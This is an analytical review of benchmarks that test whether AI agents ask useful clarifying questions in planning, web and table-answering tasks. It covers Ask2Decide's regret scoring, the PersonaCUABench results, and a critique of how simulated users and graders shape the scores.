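In the experiments with shortened instructions, the agent needed most of the deleted details, so a question about almost any gap could help. But when someone plans deliveries or nursing shifts, many things may differ from the records on a given day, and only a few of them affect the plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about those few. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, including routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending sweets.

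Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver (a program that searches for the best plan under a set of rules) can work out whether a missing fact matters. The closest earlier benchmark, *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026), relied on judgement for this. It withheld 178 requirements from 100 optimisation problems and graded each requirement by how badly its absence could damage the mathematical model. Agents scored well if their questions identified the missing requirements, but they never had to produce a plan.

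### Asking an operator

In Ask2Decide, the agent receives a short request, such as planning the morning's rides to minimize total distance, and records of addresses, distances, time windows and vehicle capacities. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, holds several facts that the records lack. Each fact concerns one object, for instance that Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, or that a carer's certificate has lapsed although the records still list the carer as qualified. Some are accidents or new orders from that morning, and others are unwritten standing rules.

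The operator answers only questions about specific objects. For example, the agent can learn about the 10:00 deadline by asking when vehicle 1 has to be back, but not by asking "Any other constraints?" The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent can use a solver throughout, and is warned that its first plan will be carried out and scored. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

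A real dispatcher who heard "Is anything different today?" would probably mention the early return. Low scores on Ask2Decide therefore show that agents are poor at choosing specific questions, but the agents may do better with someone who volunteers information.

### The regret of not knowing a fact

Tang, Fan and colleagues score a plan by its loss:

$$\ell(x;\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if plan } x \text{ is infeasible in } \theta\\[4pt] \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{f(x;\theta)-z(\theta)}{|z(\theta)|}\right\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

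Here $\theta$ is a version of the problem with a particular set of facts, $f(x;\theta)$ is the cost of plan $x$ in that version, and $z(\theta)$ is the cost of the best feasible plan. If the shortest possible route is 100 km, a 110 km route has a loss of 0.1. A plan that breaks a rule has a loss of 1, however short its route. (Where the aim is to maximise profit, the difference in the numerator changes sign.)

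The regret of not knowing a fact $h$ is

$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_{x}\,\max\left\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\right\}$$

where $S$ is the set of other hidden facts that the agent already knows, $\theta_S$ is the problem according to the records and those facts, and $\theta_{S\cup\{h\}}$ is the same problem with $h$ added. For each plan, the solver takes the larger of its two losses, with and without $h$. It then looks for the plan whose larger loss is smallest. The regret is zero if a single plan is best in both versions, and in that case learning $h$ cannot improve the decision.

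This rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities, so it treats a rare accident and an everyday change alike. An agent limited to 15 messages should also consider which changes are likely.

Tang, Fan and colleagues calculate the regret of each fact twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. The two numbers can be very different. In a task with two vehicles that give people door-to-door rides, the records say that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it must return by 10:00. An earlier deadline can only rule plans out, which simplifies the calculation. A plan that misses 10:00 has a loss of 1 if the deadline is real. A plan that meets it costs at least $z(10{:}00)$, the cost of the best such plan, whether the deadline is real or not. The safest choice is that best plan, and the regret is its extra cost compared with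 the best plan for 11:40:

$$\Delta=\frac{z(10{:}00)-z(11{:}40)}{z(11{:}40)}$$

For an agent that knows only the records, the regret is 0.353. If the shortest plan for 11:40 covers 100 km, the shortest plan for 10:00 covers 135.3 km. For an agent that knows everything else about the day, the regret is only 0.007, or 0.7 km on a 100 km plan, presumably because the other facts rule out most of the short plans in which vehicle 1 returns late. By contrast, a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes has a regret of 0 when the agent knows only the records and 0.141 when it knows everything else. An agent that ranks its questions only once, at the start, will therefore misjudge how much some of them matter.

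Ignoring a fact can be harmful even when its regret is small. Regret is calculated for a cautious planner who knows that the deadline might be 10:00 and chooses a plan that works either way. The regret here is 0.007. It would be zero if any of the best plans for 11:40 also met the 10:00 deadline, so all of those plans must miss it. An agent that knows everything else but trusts the records about vehicle 1, and finds the best plan on that basis, will therefore submit an infeasible plan and lose the full 1 point.

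A fact can have large consequences without being worth a question. In the sweet-blending task, the best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup still cost what the records say. The same blend is the most profitable at either price, so the $450 loss is unavoidable, and an agent that knows the other facts has a regret of 0 if it doesn't ask about this one. The price of maltose has also changed, and at the recorded price the best profit would be $5,110. This change alters the best blend, and the regret from not knowing about it is 0.093. That is far less than the 45% fall in profit because no choice of blend could have avoided most of the fall.

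### Twins

An agent could learn many relevant facts by asking about everything it can think of. To detect this, Tang, Fan and colleagues added twins, which are zero-regret facts of the same form as relevant ones but about other objects. The twin of vehicle 1's deadline is a note that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it. The 43 tasks contain 131 relevant facts, 95 twins and 9 other facts that make no difference. An agent that asks indiscriminately should learn roughly equal shares of the relevant facts and the twins, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn a larger share of the relevant facts.

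Even an excellent agent would learn some twins, however, because it doesn't know the operator's answer before it asks. A 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 changes nothing, but a 9:00 deadline might have forced a new plan, so asking could have been sensible. In most tasks, the regret compares the records with the one fact that turned out to be true, whereas value of information takes every possible answer into account. The agent can rule out only some twins in advance, such as a closure on a road that no good route uses.

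It is therefore unclear how large a gap between relevant facts and twins a good agent could achieve. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest finding out by building an agent that uses regret to choose its questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes such a method for learning a user's preferences. The program finds the choice with the smallest worst-case regret and the case in which that choice would do worst. It then asks about the unknown quantity that could reduce the regret most, and can stop when the remaining regret is acceptable. To apply this to Ask2Decide, someone would first have to list everything that might have changed since the records were made, and a real agent has no such list.

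### What the agents found out

Tang, Fan and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator and compared each model's first plans with the plans it made when given every hidden fact at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Infeasible first plans | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
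| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When agents had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were infeasible, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start, so weak planning does not explain most of the failures. An average task has three relevant facts, and missing one can make a plan infeasible, so an agent that learns half of them will still usually fail.

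The three models that asked regularly showed a weak preference for relevant facts, learning 39% to 52% of them and 32% to 41% of the twins. The operator sometimes volunteered a fact, but the gap is about the same if we count only facts the models asked about (39% of relevant facts against 27% of twins for GPT-6.1 Sol). Some of the preference could be chance. Each model attempted each task once, and the 95% intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol run from 42% to 63% for relevant facts and from 30% to 53% for twins. We can't determine from these intervals whether the difference is due to chance, because both rates come from the same tasks and Tang, Fan and colleagues give no interval for the difference.

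The share of relevant facts learned is also a crude measure, because it weights every relevant fact equally even though their regrets range from 0.003 to 0.836. An agent that found only the one high-regret fact in a task would score worse than an agent that found only the two low-regret ones.

The preference for relevant facts disappeared on the large tasks. Seventeen tasks involve many named objects, such as flights, ships or work orders, but are still small enough for the solver to prove which plan is best. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, compared with 3.3 on the easiest tasks, but it learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. The other two models that asked regularly also learned slightly more of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.88 on these tasks, compared with 0.07 when it had all the facts, so it could have solved most of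 them if it had known what to ask.

On the 26 tasks left after excluding these 17, GPT-6.1 Sol learned about 62% of the relevant facts and 42% of the twins, a gap of about 20 points. The gap was about 13 points for Gemini and 9 for DeepSeek. The agents seem to work out what matters when a problem is small. In the easiest tasks, the records list six or seven candidate plans, so an agent can see what would make it switch from one to another. With dozens of flights and gates, it would have to use the solver to test which changes would disrupt its plan.

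These comparisons don't show that extra questions are useless, because large tasks give an agent more to ask about. It can ask more questions and still cover a smaller part of the problem. To measure how the number of questions affects results, a researcher would have to vary the question limit on the same tasks.

### Plans made after a rejection

Tang, Fan and colleagues use the first plan as the main score because it is the only one the agent makes before any feedback. The agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan failed. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three models' losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45, so the final plans alone would make those three look equally good at asking.

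For the same reason, an improvement between the first plan and the last is weak evidence about the effect of clarifying questions. It shows that the agent responds to being corrected, which is useful when a bad plan can be withdrawn but not when the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the user's archive.

Corrections also helped less on larger problems. The three models that asked regularly finished with a loss of at most 0.13 on the easy and medium tasks, but all four models finished with a loss between 0.77 and 0.82 on the 17 large tasks.

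### Human and simulated operators

Simulated users are often more helpful than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in the customer's role in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users tended to give complete information early, and they adapted to an agent's mistakes without complaint where people would object. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

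The error can go in either direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 67% to 76% when they changed only the model that played the customer. They also had people attempt some of these tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded with 31% of the American participants on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Each group of tasks contained just three, and five runs are too few to rank tasks reliably, so chance probably accounts for some of the mismatch.

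For Ask2Decide, Tang, Fan and colleagues recruited 19 people to play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks. They wrote 321 replies to an agent that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants were not experts in nursing rosters or job scheduling, so the researchers let them see the hidden facts and a check of each plan against the true conditions, and gave them an optional helper that explained which fact a question was about.

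The researchers then compared these replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model given the facts and the rules for answering in a single prompt. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the default operator's. A person might say only that the plan won't work, leaving the agent to find out why. The default operator usually gives the reason, so a benchmark that uses it gives agents little reason to ask a follow-up question.

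Tang, Fan and colleagues used the human replies to build a better simulated operator, CalOp, which was also the operator for the four-model comparison. It composes each reply in three steps:

- Ordinary code draws the type of reply at random, at the rates observed in nine of the participants. It decides whether to accept, reject, hint at or correct a plan, how long the reply should be, and how many facts it may contain.
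- A language model picks out the facts that the agent's message asks about. If the agent names an object about which something has changed, the reply must include the change, with exact numbers.
- A second call to the model writes the reply, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan, close to the human rate. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, it was on average about half as far from people as the default operator was. About 1% of its answers to test questions were wrong or invented. The comparison with people somewhat favours CalOp, because the 321 human replies include those of the nine participants whose behaviour was used to set its rates.

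CalOp resembles people least on first plans, which are the focus of the main results. The researchers compared final plans and found them similar, with an average loss of 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the default operator. But 33% of DeepSeek's first plans were infeasible with people, compared with 16 of 24 in a later test with CalOp. Only 22 of those 24 tasks had human sessions, but even if the other two were both among the failures, 14 of 22 first plans (64%) were infeasible with CalOp, about twice the rate with people.

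CalOp may not be the only cause of this. In the later test, which used a different solver and extra code to enforce the rules for answering, the default operator's results were almost as bad, with 14 of 24 first plans infeasible. Still, the agents' first plans might fail less often with a real dispatcher than the range of 58% to 98% suggests. The main conclusion holds with human operators. When they gave DeepSeek every fact in the first message, 6% of its first plans were infeasible, compared with 33% when it had to ask.

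### Whether agents use the facts they learn

Ask2Decide records which facts an agent learned, but not whether the agent used them. Tang, Fan and colleagues attribute most of the loss to agents not asking about what matters. Agents learned only a small share of the relevant facts, which supports this explanation, but ignoring facts they had learned would also add to the loss.

The successful plans are the best evidence that agents do use answers. When building the tasks, the researchers checked that plans that were optimal without the relevant facts stopped being optimal once those facts were included. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was optimal in 28% of tasks, or about 12 of 43, and it could hardly have found those plans without using the operator's answers. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, produced no optimal first plans. The failures are harder to interpret. An agent that learned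 two of three relevant facts may have failed because it lacked the third or because it ignored one of the two.

The existing data could separate these explanations. If $D$ is the set of facts the operator disclosed before the first plan $x_1$, the judge could calculate $\ell(x_1;\theta_D)$, the plan's loss in a world where only those facts have changed. A plan that is feasible according to the records but infeasible in $\theta_D$ must conflict with something the operator said. A researcher could also easily swap an answer, such as changing the deadline for vehicle 1 from 10:00 to 9:30, then have the solver find the new best plan and see whether the agent's plan changes to match.

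Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from long workflow tasks, then used a language model to label what went wrong in runs where the agent asked something. According to these labels, agents ignored, misapplied or only partly used a correct answer in 7% to 15% of these runs, depending on the agent. They asked about the wrong thing much more often, in 35% to 47% of the runs.

Agents sometimes succeeded despite neglecting an answer. Judging from the percentages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 neglected an answer in about 17 runs and failed the task in only 3 of them, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in about 16 runs and failed in 13. Perhaps the answers Sonnet neglected mattered less, or the labels were wrong. Labels based on single runs also miss cases where the plan happens to agree with the answer but would have been the same without it.

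*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated mistakes directly in 307 household tasks. In one example, the agent has to remove wrinkles from a suit in a house with no iron, for a user who worries about very hot tools. The agent learns of each constraint only when it proposes a plan that breaks it. Across ten models, agents broke known constraints 0.3 times per task when these were facts about the house and 0.5 times when they were the user's wishes. About 18% of tasks ended early because the agent went two turns in a row without hitting a new constraint and still had no valid plan. The agents learned these constraints from rejected plans rather than answers to their own questions, and they may treat the two differently.

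The reported averages imply that the agents ran into roughly a dozen of the user's constraints per task. The repeats are few by comparison, so the agents respected most of what they had learned. Forgetting explains some of the cases where they didn't. When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints again at every turn, the share of tasks that ended with a valid plan typically rose by 5 to 15 points. But the share that ended with a valid plan that was also good enough to do the job rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. Many of the extra valid plans were evidently poor, such as a plan that avoids hot tools but leaves the suit wrinkled.

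## Requiring a computer-use agent to ask first

*PersonaCUABench* tested computer-use agents, which operate websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to ask the user at least one question before it acted. On average it did no better than when it could choose whether to ask, and it did worse on one group of tasks.

The average would stay flat if the agent ignored the answers, but also if the answers held nothing useful or if the effects of good and bad answers cancelled out.

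### One task, five requests

The benchmark has 74 web tasks. In 38 of them, the agent gathers information from live websites, and in the other 36 it takes an action, such as ordering food or booking a stay, on a replica of a real site. The information tasks come from *Odysseys* (2026), which splits each task into 3 to 12 requirements and has a language model judge each one separately. The action tasks come from *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from copies of 11 popular sites. Its program inspects what the agent changed on the site and passes the run only if every expected change matches exactly.

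Each agent attempts every task five times. It gets the original instruction once. The other four times, a simulated user with a detailed profile rewrites the instruction. The simulated user sees the original as an expert's checklist of what would fully satisfy the user, and may say as much or as little as a person with that profile would. Some requests leave things out, and some add new conditions. The agent sees only the conversation and can ask up to five questions.

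Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rephrased ones. Each model's score fell by between 28% and 45%.

The original instruction serves as an imperfect full-information condition. An agent can score lower on a rephrased request because the request lacks information or because it asks for something different while the scoring still follows the original. No clarifying question could close the part of the gap caused by asking for something different.

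### Raised, engaged and met

The researchers gave each requirement three labels to locate the losses. A requirement is *raised* if the user stated it, clearly implied it or confirmed it when asked. It is *engaged* if the agent pursued it, addressed it or asked about it, correctly or not. It is *met* if the outcome satisfies it.

One user in a hurry wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The result met three of the four requirements, but the user, who had wanted a dinner rather than a list of options, rated it 2 out of 5.

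Of the 2,664 runs with rephrased requests, 1,230 scored lower than the same model had with the original instruction. The researchers assigned one main cause to each of these lower-scoring runs.

| Main cause of the loss | Share of runs that lost points |
|---|---|
| Agent engaged with what the user raised and still missed a requirement | 59.9% |
| User never raised the missed requirements | 17.1% |
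| Agent never engaged with a requirement the user raised | 2.1% |
| Agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| Agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |

The first row suggests that agents usually understand the user's answer and then make a mistake. It is weaker evidence that answers matter than it looks, because asking about a requirement already counts as engaging with it. The row includes an agent that asks which restaurant the user prefers and then books a different one, as well as an agent that tries to book the right one but mistypes the date. The 59.9% may therefore include cases where the agent ignored the answer.

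The labelling model also applies the "engaged" label readily. In a sample that two people checked, it marked 95.8% of requirements as engaged, so a requirement that was raised but went wrong nearly always counts as engaged too. The two people agreed well with the model on which requirements the agent had met (0.72 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement on the other two labels ranged from 0.20 to 0.55.

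Some of the 1,230 losses must be bad luck, since each model attempted each request only once. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks three times with nothing changed. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs but succeeded all three times on only 45.4% of tasks, so it must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 18% and 37% of tasks. An unlucky run in *PersonaCUABench* would usually be counted in the first row of the table, because the user had raised the requirement and the agent had worked on it.

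### What happened when GPT-6 Astra had to ask

The researchers reran GPT-6 Astra on all 370 requests with the same opening messages, tools, limits, simulated users and judges. The only change was that the agent had to ask a question first.

| Tasks and requests | Runs | Runs with a question | Completion | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, original | 38 | 21% → 100% | 0.762 → 0.776 | +0.013 (−0.030 to +0.054) |
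| Information, rephrased | 152 | 23% → 100% | 0.582 → 0.549 | −0.032 (−0.065 to +0.001) |
| Action, original | 36 | 25% → 100% | 0.583 → 0.472 | −0.111 (−0.250 to 0.000) |
| Action, rephrased | 144 | 53% → 100% | 0.278 → 0.285 | +0.007 (−0.042 to +0.056) |
| All rephrased | 296 | 38% → 100% | 0.434 → 0.421 | −0.013 (−0.042 to +0.018) |

Based on the last row, an average gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely. In Pu and colleagues' workflow tasks, by contrast, letting the agent ask raised success by 11 to 42 points.

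One reason for the difference is what GPT-6 Astra asked about. On information tasks, users had raised 75.7% of the requirements by the end of the conversation when questions were optional, and 74.0% when they were compulsory. The extra questions did not get users to state more of the requirements they had left out, so the answers had little chance to help. This is the most direct evidence in the experiment, and it is consistent with the finding that only 24% of the agents' voluntary questions, and 15% of GPT-6 Astra's 158, targeted an omitted requirement.

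Asking before acting probably makes good questions harder to find. The agent hasn't yet opened the website, so it doesn't know what choices it will face there. It may also have asked too little, since it averaged 2.4 questions per run. In customer-service tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing up to two questions did not raise success, while raising the limit from 6 to 16 did. (Few people would sit through 16 questions to order a pizza.)

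The simulated users also answer differently. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about details the researchers removed, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. The one in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated everyday tasks, declines any question outside its list of hidden facts. The one in *PersonaCUABench* answers from the checklist where it can, and otherwise says whatever the person it simulates plausibly would. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with the task.

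A user who improvises can be realistic, since real people also have wishes that no benchmark designer wrote down. But when the scoring follows a fixed instruction, an improvised wish can easily lower the score and is very unlikely to raise it.

But conflicting answers can't explain the overall fall from 0.689 to 0.441, because the main experiment had only about 55 of them. Even if every one had turned a perfect run into a complete failure, the average for rephrased requests would have dropped by about 0.02. Conflicting answers matter more when every run contains a question.

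### Answers that lead the agent astray

The harm is clearest on the original action requests because GPT-6 Astra had to ask first even though the instructions were already complete. Five of the 36 tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. If six results had changed by chance alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the counts are only weak evidence of harm.

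The conversations are better evidence. In all five new failures, the simulated user's reply added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year that didn't match the site's data or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the reply and never submitted anything. The opening request was the same in both runs, so the reply is the most likely cause of the failures.

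The same pattern appears in the task where the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, which was sensible for people living in those years. But Garg and colleagues had fixed the dates on their replica sites to make runs repeatable, and this site had data only for 2024. An agent that ignored the user's answer and picked a date the site offered could have scored higher than one that followed it.

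An agent's score can therefore stay flat or fall even when its actions depend strongly on the user's answers. The wrong-year task doesn't prove this dependence. Its four failed requests were also worded differently from the original, which passed, and an agent can pick a wrong year without being given one. In another travel task, Gemini 3.8 Flash booked for 2025 when the user had not given a year, and the passenger form failed. Changing the same user's answer to "2024" would settle the question. If the agent then chose 2024 and passed, the answer made the difference.

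A second experiment with GPT-6 Astra also changed the agent's behaviour without clearly improving task completion. The researchers showed the agent each user's profile but did not require it to ask a question. On information tasks, its typical answer to older users shrank from 2,688 to 2,378 characters, and their completion fell by 0.070. Experts got longer answers and rated them 0.34 points higher on the five-point scale, with no clear change in completion. The agent was evidently adapting to its users, but this either did not show up in task completion or showed up as a loss.

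Harmful answers could also have offset some useful ones. The compulsory question lowered the score on the original action requests by 19%. If it did the same to the rephrased action requests, their score would have dropped by about 0.05, and useful answers would have had to add about 0.06 to leave it nearly unchanged. This is a rough guess based on a net change of four tasks. It also doesn't work for the information tasks, where the compulsory question didn't lower the score on the original requests but the score on the rephrased ones still fell a little.

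### Is the problem in following through?

*PersonaCUABench* concludes that the bottleneck is carrying what the user said through a long sequence of actions. Agents do fail this way in *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), where they shopped and saved videos for people wearing smart glasses, who sometimes changed their request. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 26 tasks when the change came after it had finished, but passed the same tasks when the change came while it was still working. In 20 of them, it found everything the new request called for but left extra items in place, nearly always including one it had chosen for the original request. For example, it saved a lesson on ironing a T-shirt, and the user then asked for a tutorial on operating the iron. The agent responded by saving a suitable tutorial, but it didn't remove the first lesson.

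*PersonaCUABench* reports that when an agent working on an information task asked about a requirement the user had omitted, it then met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%). When the original instruction included the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time. Agents seem to benefit less from a fact given as a reply than from one included in the request. However, the paper gives no matching figure for runs where the user omitted the requirement and the agent never asked about it, so the 10 successes don't show how much the answers helped.

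The length of the runs counts against the researchers' explanation that agents lose track of the user's words over long sequences. If that were the cause, the rephrased requests should have produced long failures. But failed runs with those requests averaged 35 to 45 steps, depending on the group of users, compared with 51 for failed runs with the original instructions. Many runs with rephrased requests ended early, partly because users had asked the agent to stop and show them a draft. Agents also have to keep track of the original instructions through the same websites, and they do so more successfully. Everyday wording may be harder to keep track of than an expert's checklist, but the experiment doesn't test that.

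Agents can also make good use of what a user tells them when it matches what the scoring requires. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries after a failure. In one condition, agents learned only that they had failed. In the other, a simulated user with access to the evaluation explained what was wrong. The explanations raised GPT-5's success rate from 64.5% to 73.0% and Kimi 2.5's from 62.3% to 72.7%. Both conditions allowed the same number of retries, so the gain came from the content of the feedback, much as in a masking test. The feedback consisted of corrections rather than answers to questions, but the agents still had to apply it throughout a whole task.

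The scoring of action tasks weakens the conclusion further. In 138 of the 343 action runs that lost points, the agent correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft, a review or to finish the job personally. In one, a cautious older client wanted a fixed price before any job offer went out. The agent prepared an offer for $1,800, left it unsent as requested and scored zero. The checking program also makes mistakes in the agent's favour. For example, it passed a run in which the agent never posted a link to a group chat, which the original task required. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how web agents cope with unreliable sites, judged the program less accurate than a language model and used a language model to score Garg and colleagues' tasks instead.

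Only GPT-6 Astra was tested with compulsory questions, and it already asked more often than any of the other eight models. When questions were optional, it asked in 53% of the rephrased action runs and 23% of the rephrased information runs, compared with 6% and 0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requiring questions would change Gemini's behaviour far more, which could help or hurt its results.

A fairer test of the bottleneck would have each simulated user state every omitted requirement in the opening message, in their own words, and would score the result against what that user asked for. If agents then completed as many tasks as they do with the original instructions, the problem would be what agents ask and what users leave out. If they still completed few, the problem would be that agents forget the requirements, as can happen in long coding sessions, or cannot act on them.

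## Wrong after asking, right without an answer

The most common failure in *PersonaCUABench* was a requirement that the agent worked on but didn't meet. A final score can't show whether the agent asked a poor question, ignored a good answer or made an unrelated mistake. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) scored a model's decision to ask and its final answer separately. They concluded that the bottleneck is answering correctly after the user replies. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with models asking the wrong questions.

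Su and Healey used PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about financial tables and text. In one conversation, a table lists a company's sales of kefir, cheese and other dairy products in 2018 and 2019. The user asks for net sales from "cream and other", and the assistant asks which year. The user wants both, so the right answer is 5,276 and 4,228 (in thousands of dollars). Later the user asks for a percentage change without naming a product, and the assistant has to ask which one. Most turns need no clarification. The models only answer questions and don't operate tools, but the table shows the right answer after each possible reply.

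### Asking more often, answering little better

Su and Healey fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on example conversations. Before training, Llama asked a question on 0.3% of ambiguous turns and Qwen on 5%. Training raised both rates to about 70%, and both models still answered about 99% of clear questions directly. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning on PACIFIC.

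| Model after training | Asked on ambiguous turns | Right answer, if it asked | Right answer, all ambiguous turns | Right answer, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.1% | 28.4% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 35.7% |

A model that guesses on an ambiguous turn scores nothing, even if the guess is right. The overall score is therefore the share of turns on which the model asked, multiplied by its accuracy when it did:

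$$0.681 \times 0.284 = 0.194 \qquad\qquad 0.713 \times 0.180 = 0.128$$

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 320 ambiguous turns. Llama asked on 218 of them and got 62 right, while Qwen asked on 228 and got 41 right.

If Llama had asked on every ambiguous turn with the same accuracy, its score would have risen only from 19% to 28%. If it had asked no more often but always answered correctly afterwards, it would have scored 68%. Su and Healey are right that most of the loss comes after the decision to ask.

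But much of that loss probably comes from errors unrelated to clarification. The models got only 38% and 36% of the clear questions right, so they often misread the tables or miscalculated even when the user's meaning was clear. If ambiguous questions are about as hard as clear ones once the user has explained them, the exchange with the user accounts for a shortfall of about 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen.

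### A user who only says "irrelevant"

Even that smaller shortfall has two possible causes. GPT-4o plays the user and has PACIFIC's expected clarifying question and the reply to it. If the model's question means roughly the same thing, GPT-4o gives that reply. Otherwise it says only "irrelevant", and the model gets no information about what the user wants, but the turn still counts as one on which the model asked.

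Suppose a model uses real replies as well as it uses the information in clear questions, and always fails when the user replies "irrelevant". Its accuracy after asking is then its accuracy on clear questions times $m$, the share of its questions that match the expected one. For Llama, $m$ would have to be 0.284 / 0.380 = 0.75, and for Qwen 0.180 / 0.357 = 0.50. Missing the expected question a quarter of the time for Llama and half the time for Qwen would therefore explain the whole shortfall, even if neither model ignored any replies. Su and Healey acknowledge that a model may ask the wrong question, but they don't report how often the user said "irrelevant".

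The rule can also reject sensible questions. In another PACIFIC conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in stock-based compensation, which the tables break down by type of award and by category of expense. The expected question is which type the user means, and the reply is "Sales and marketing." A model that asked whether the user meant the total would probably get the reply "irrelevant", whereas a person would say no and name the category.

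One of Su and Healey's side experiments gives their conclusion some support. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence reason for each of the assistant's turns, such as that the table has different values for 2018 and 2019 but the user didn't specify a year. A reason like that practically contains the question the model should ask. When a version of Llama trained on these reasons was given them, it asked on 96% of ambiguous turns, up from 69%, and its accuracy on clear questions rose from 32% to 57%. But after asking, it answered correctly only 13% of the time, compared with 14% without the reasons. If poor questions were the main problem, the reasons should have improved its accuracy after asking. I would not put much weight on this, though, because Su and Healey suspect that many of the reasons were noisy, and training on them had already made the model worse.

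To separate the effect of poor questions from that of poor use of replies, a researcher could put PACIFIC's own question and reply into every conversation and have the model answer from there. Every question would then ask for the missing fact, so any improvement over the model's usual accuracy would measure how much its own questions had lowered it. A second version, the full-information condition, would put the same fact into the request ("What were net sales from cream and other in 2018 and 2019?"). If Llama scored 28% with its own questions, 37% with the inserted exchange and 38% with the complete request, its questions would be at fault. If the inserted exchange raised its score only to 29%, the fault would lie in how it uses replies.

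The researchers could get an answer sooner by scoring only the existing transcripts in which the user gave the real reply. But these may be the easier conversations, because a model that can tell what is missing probably understands the table better.

### Success by guessing

In the 28 clarification tasks of *EgoUseBench*, the smart-glasses benchmark, the wearer's request could refer to more than one object in view. The agent's first question gets the full reply however the agent words it, so the benchmark doesn't have the "irrelevant" problem. Asking uses one of the agent's 20 steps. The scoring program checks only the final shopping cart or saved list, so an agent can pass without asking.

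Across six models, the agents asked clarifying questions in only 3 of 168 runs, but five of the six models still completed at least half of the tasks. For each of the 78 successful runs by four of these models, Chen and colleagues read what the agent had seen and heard before it chose the item it kept.

| Model | Runs with a question | Successes out of 28 | A reply settled it | Other evidence settled it | Still ambiguous | Unclear |
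|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

In 69 of the 78 successes, the agent chose the right item while the request could still have meant a different one. In one task, the user asks for the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, which has Trolli on its left and Russell Stover on its right. Terra asked which one the user meant, learned that it was the one on the left, and added Trolli to the cart. The other three agents added Trolli without asking, and all four passed with identical carts.

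Even Terra's run doesn't show that the reply made a difference, since Terra might have picked Trolli anyway. Changing the reply to "the one on the right" would show whether Terra's choice depends on the reply.

A simple formula shows how guessing inflates the success rate. Suppose an agent asks on a share $a$ of the tasks and always follows the reply, and guesses correctly with probability $g$ on the rest:

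$$S = a + (1-a)\,g$$

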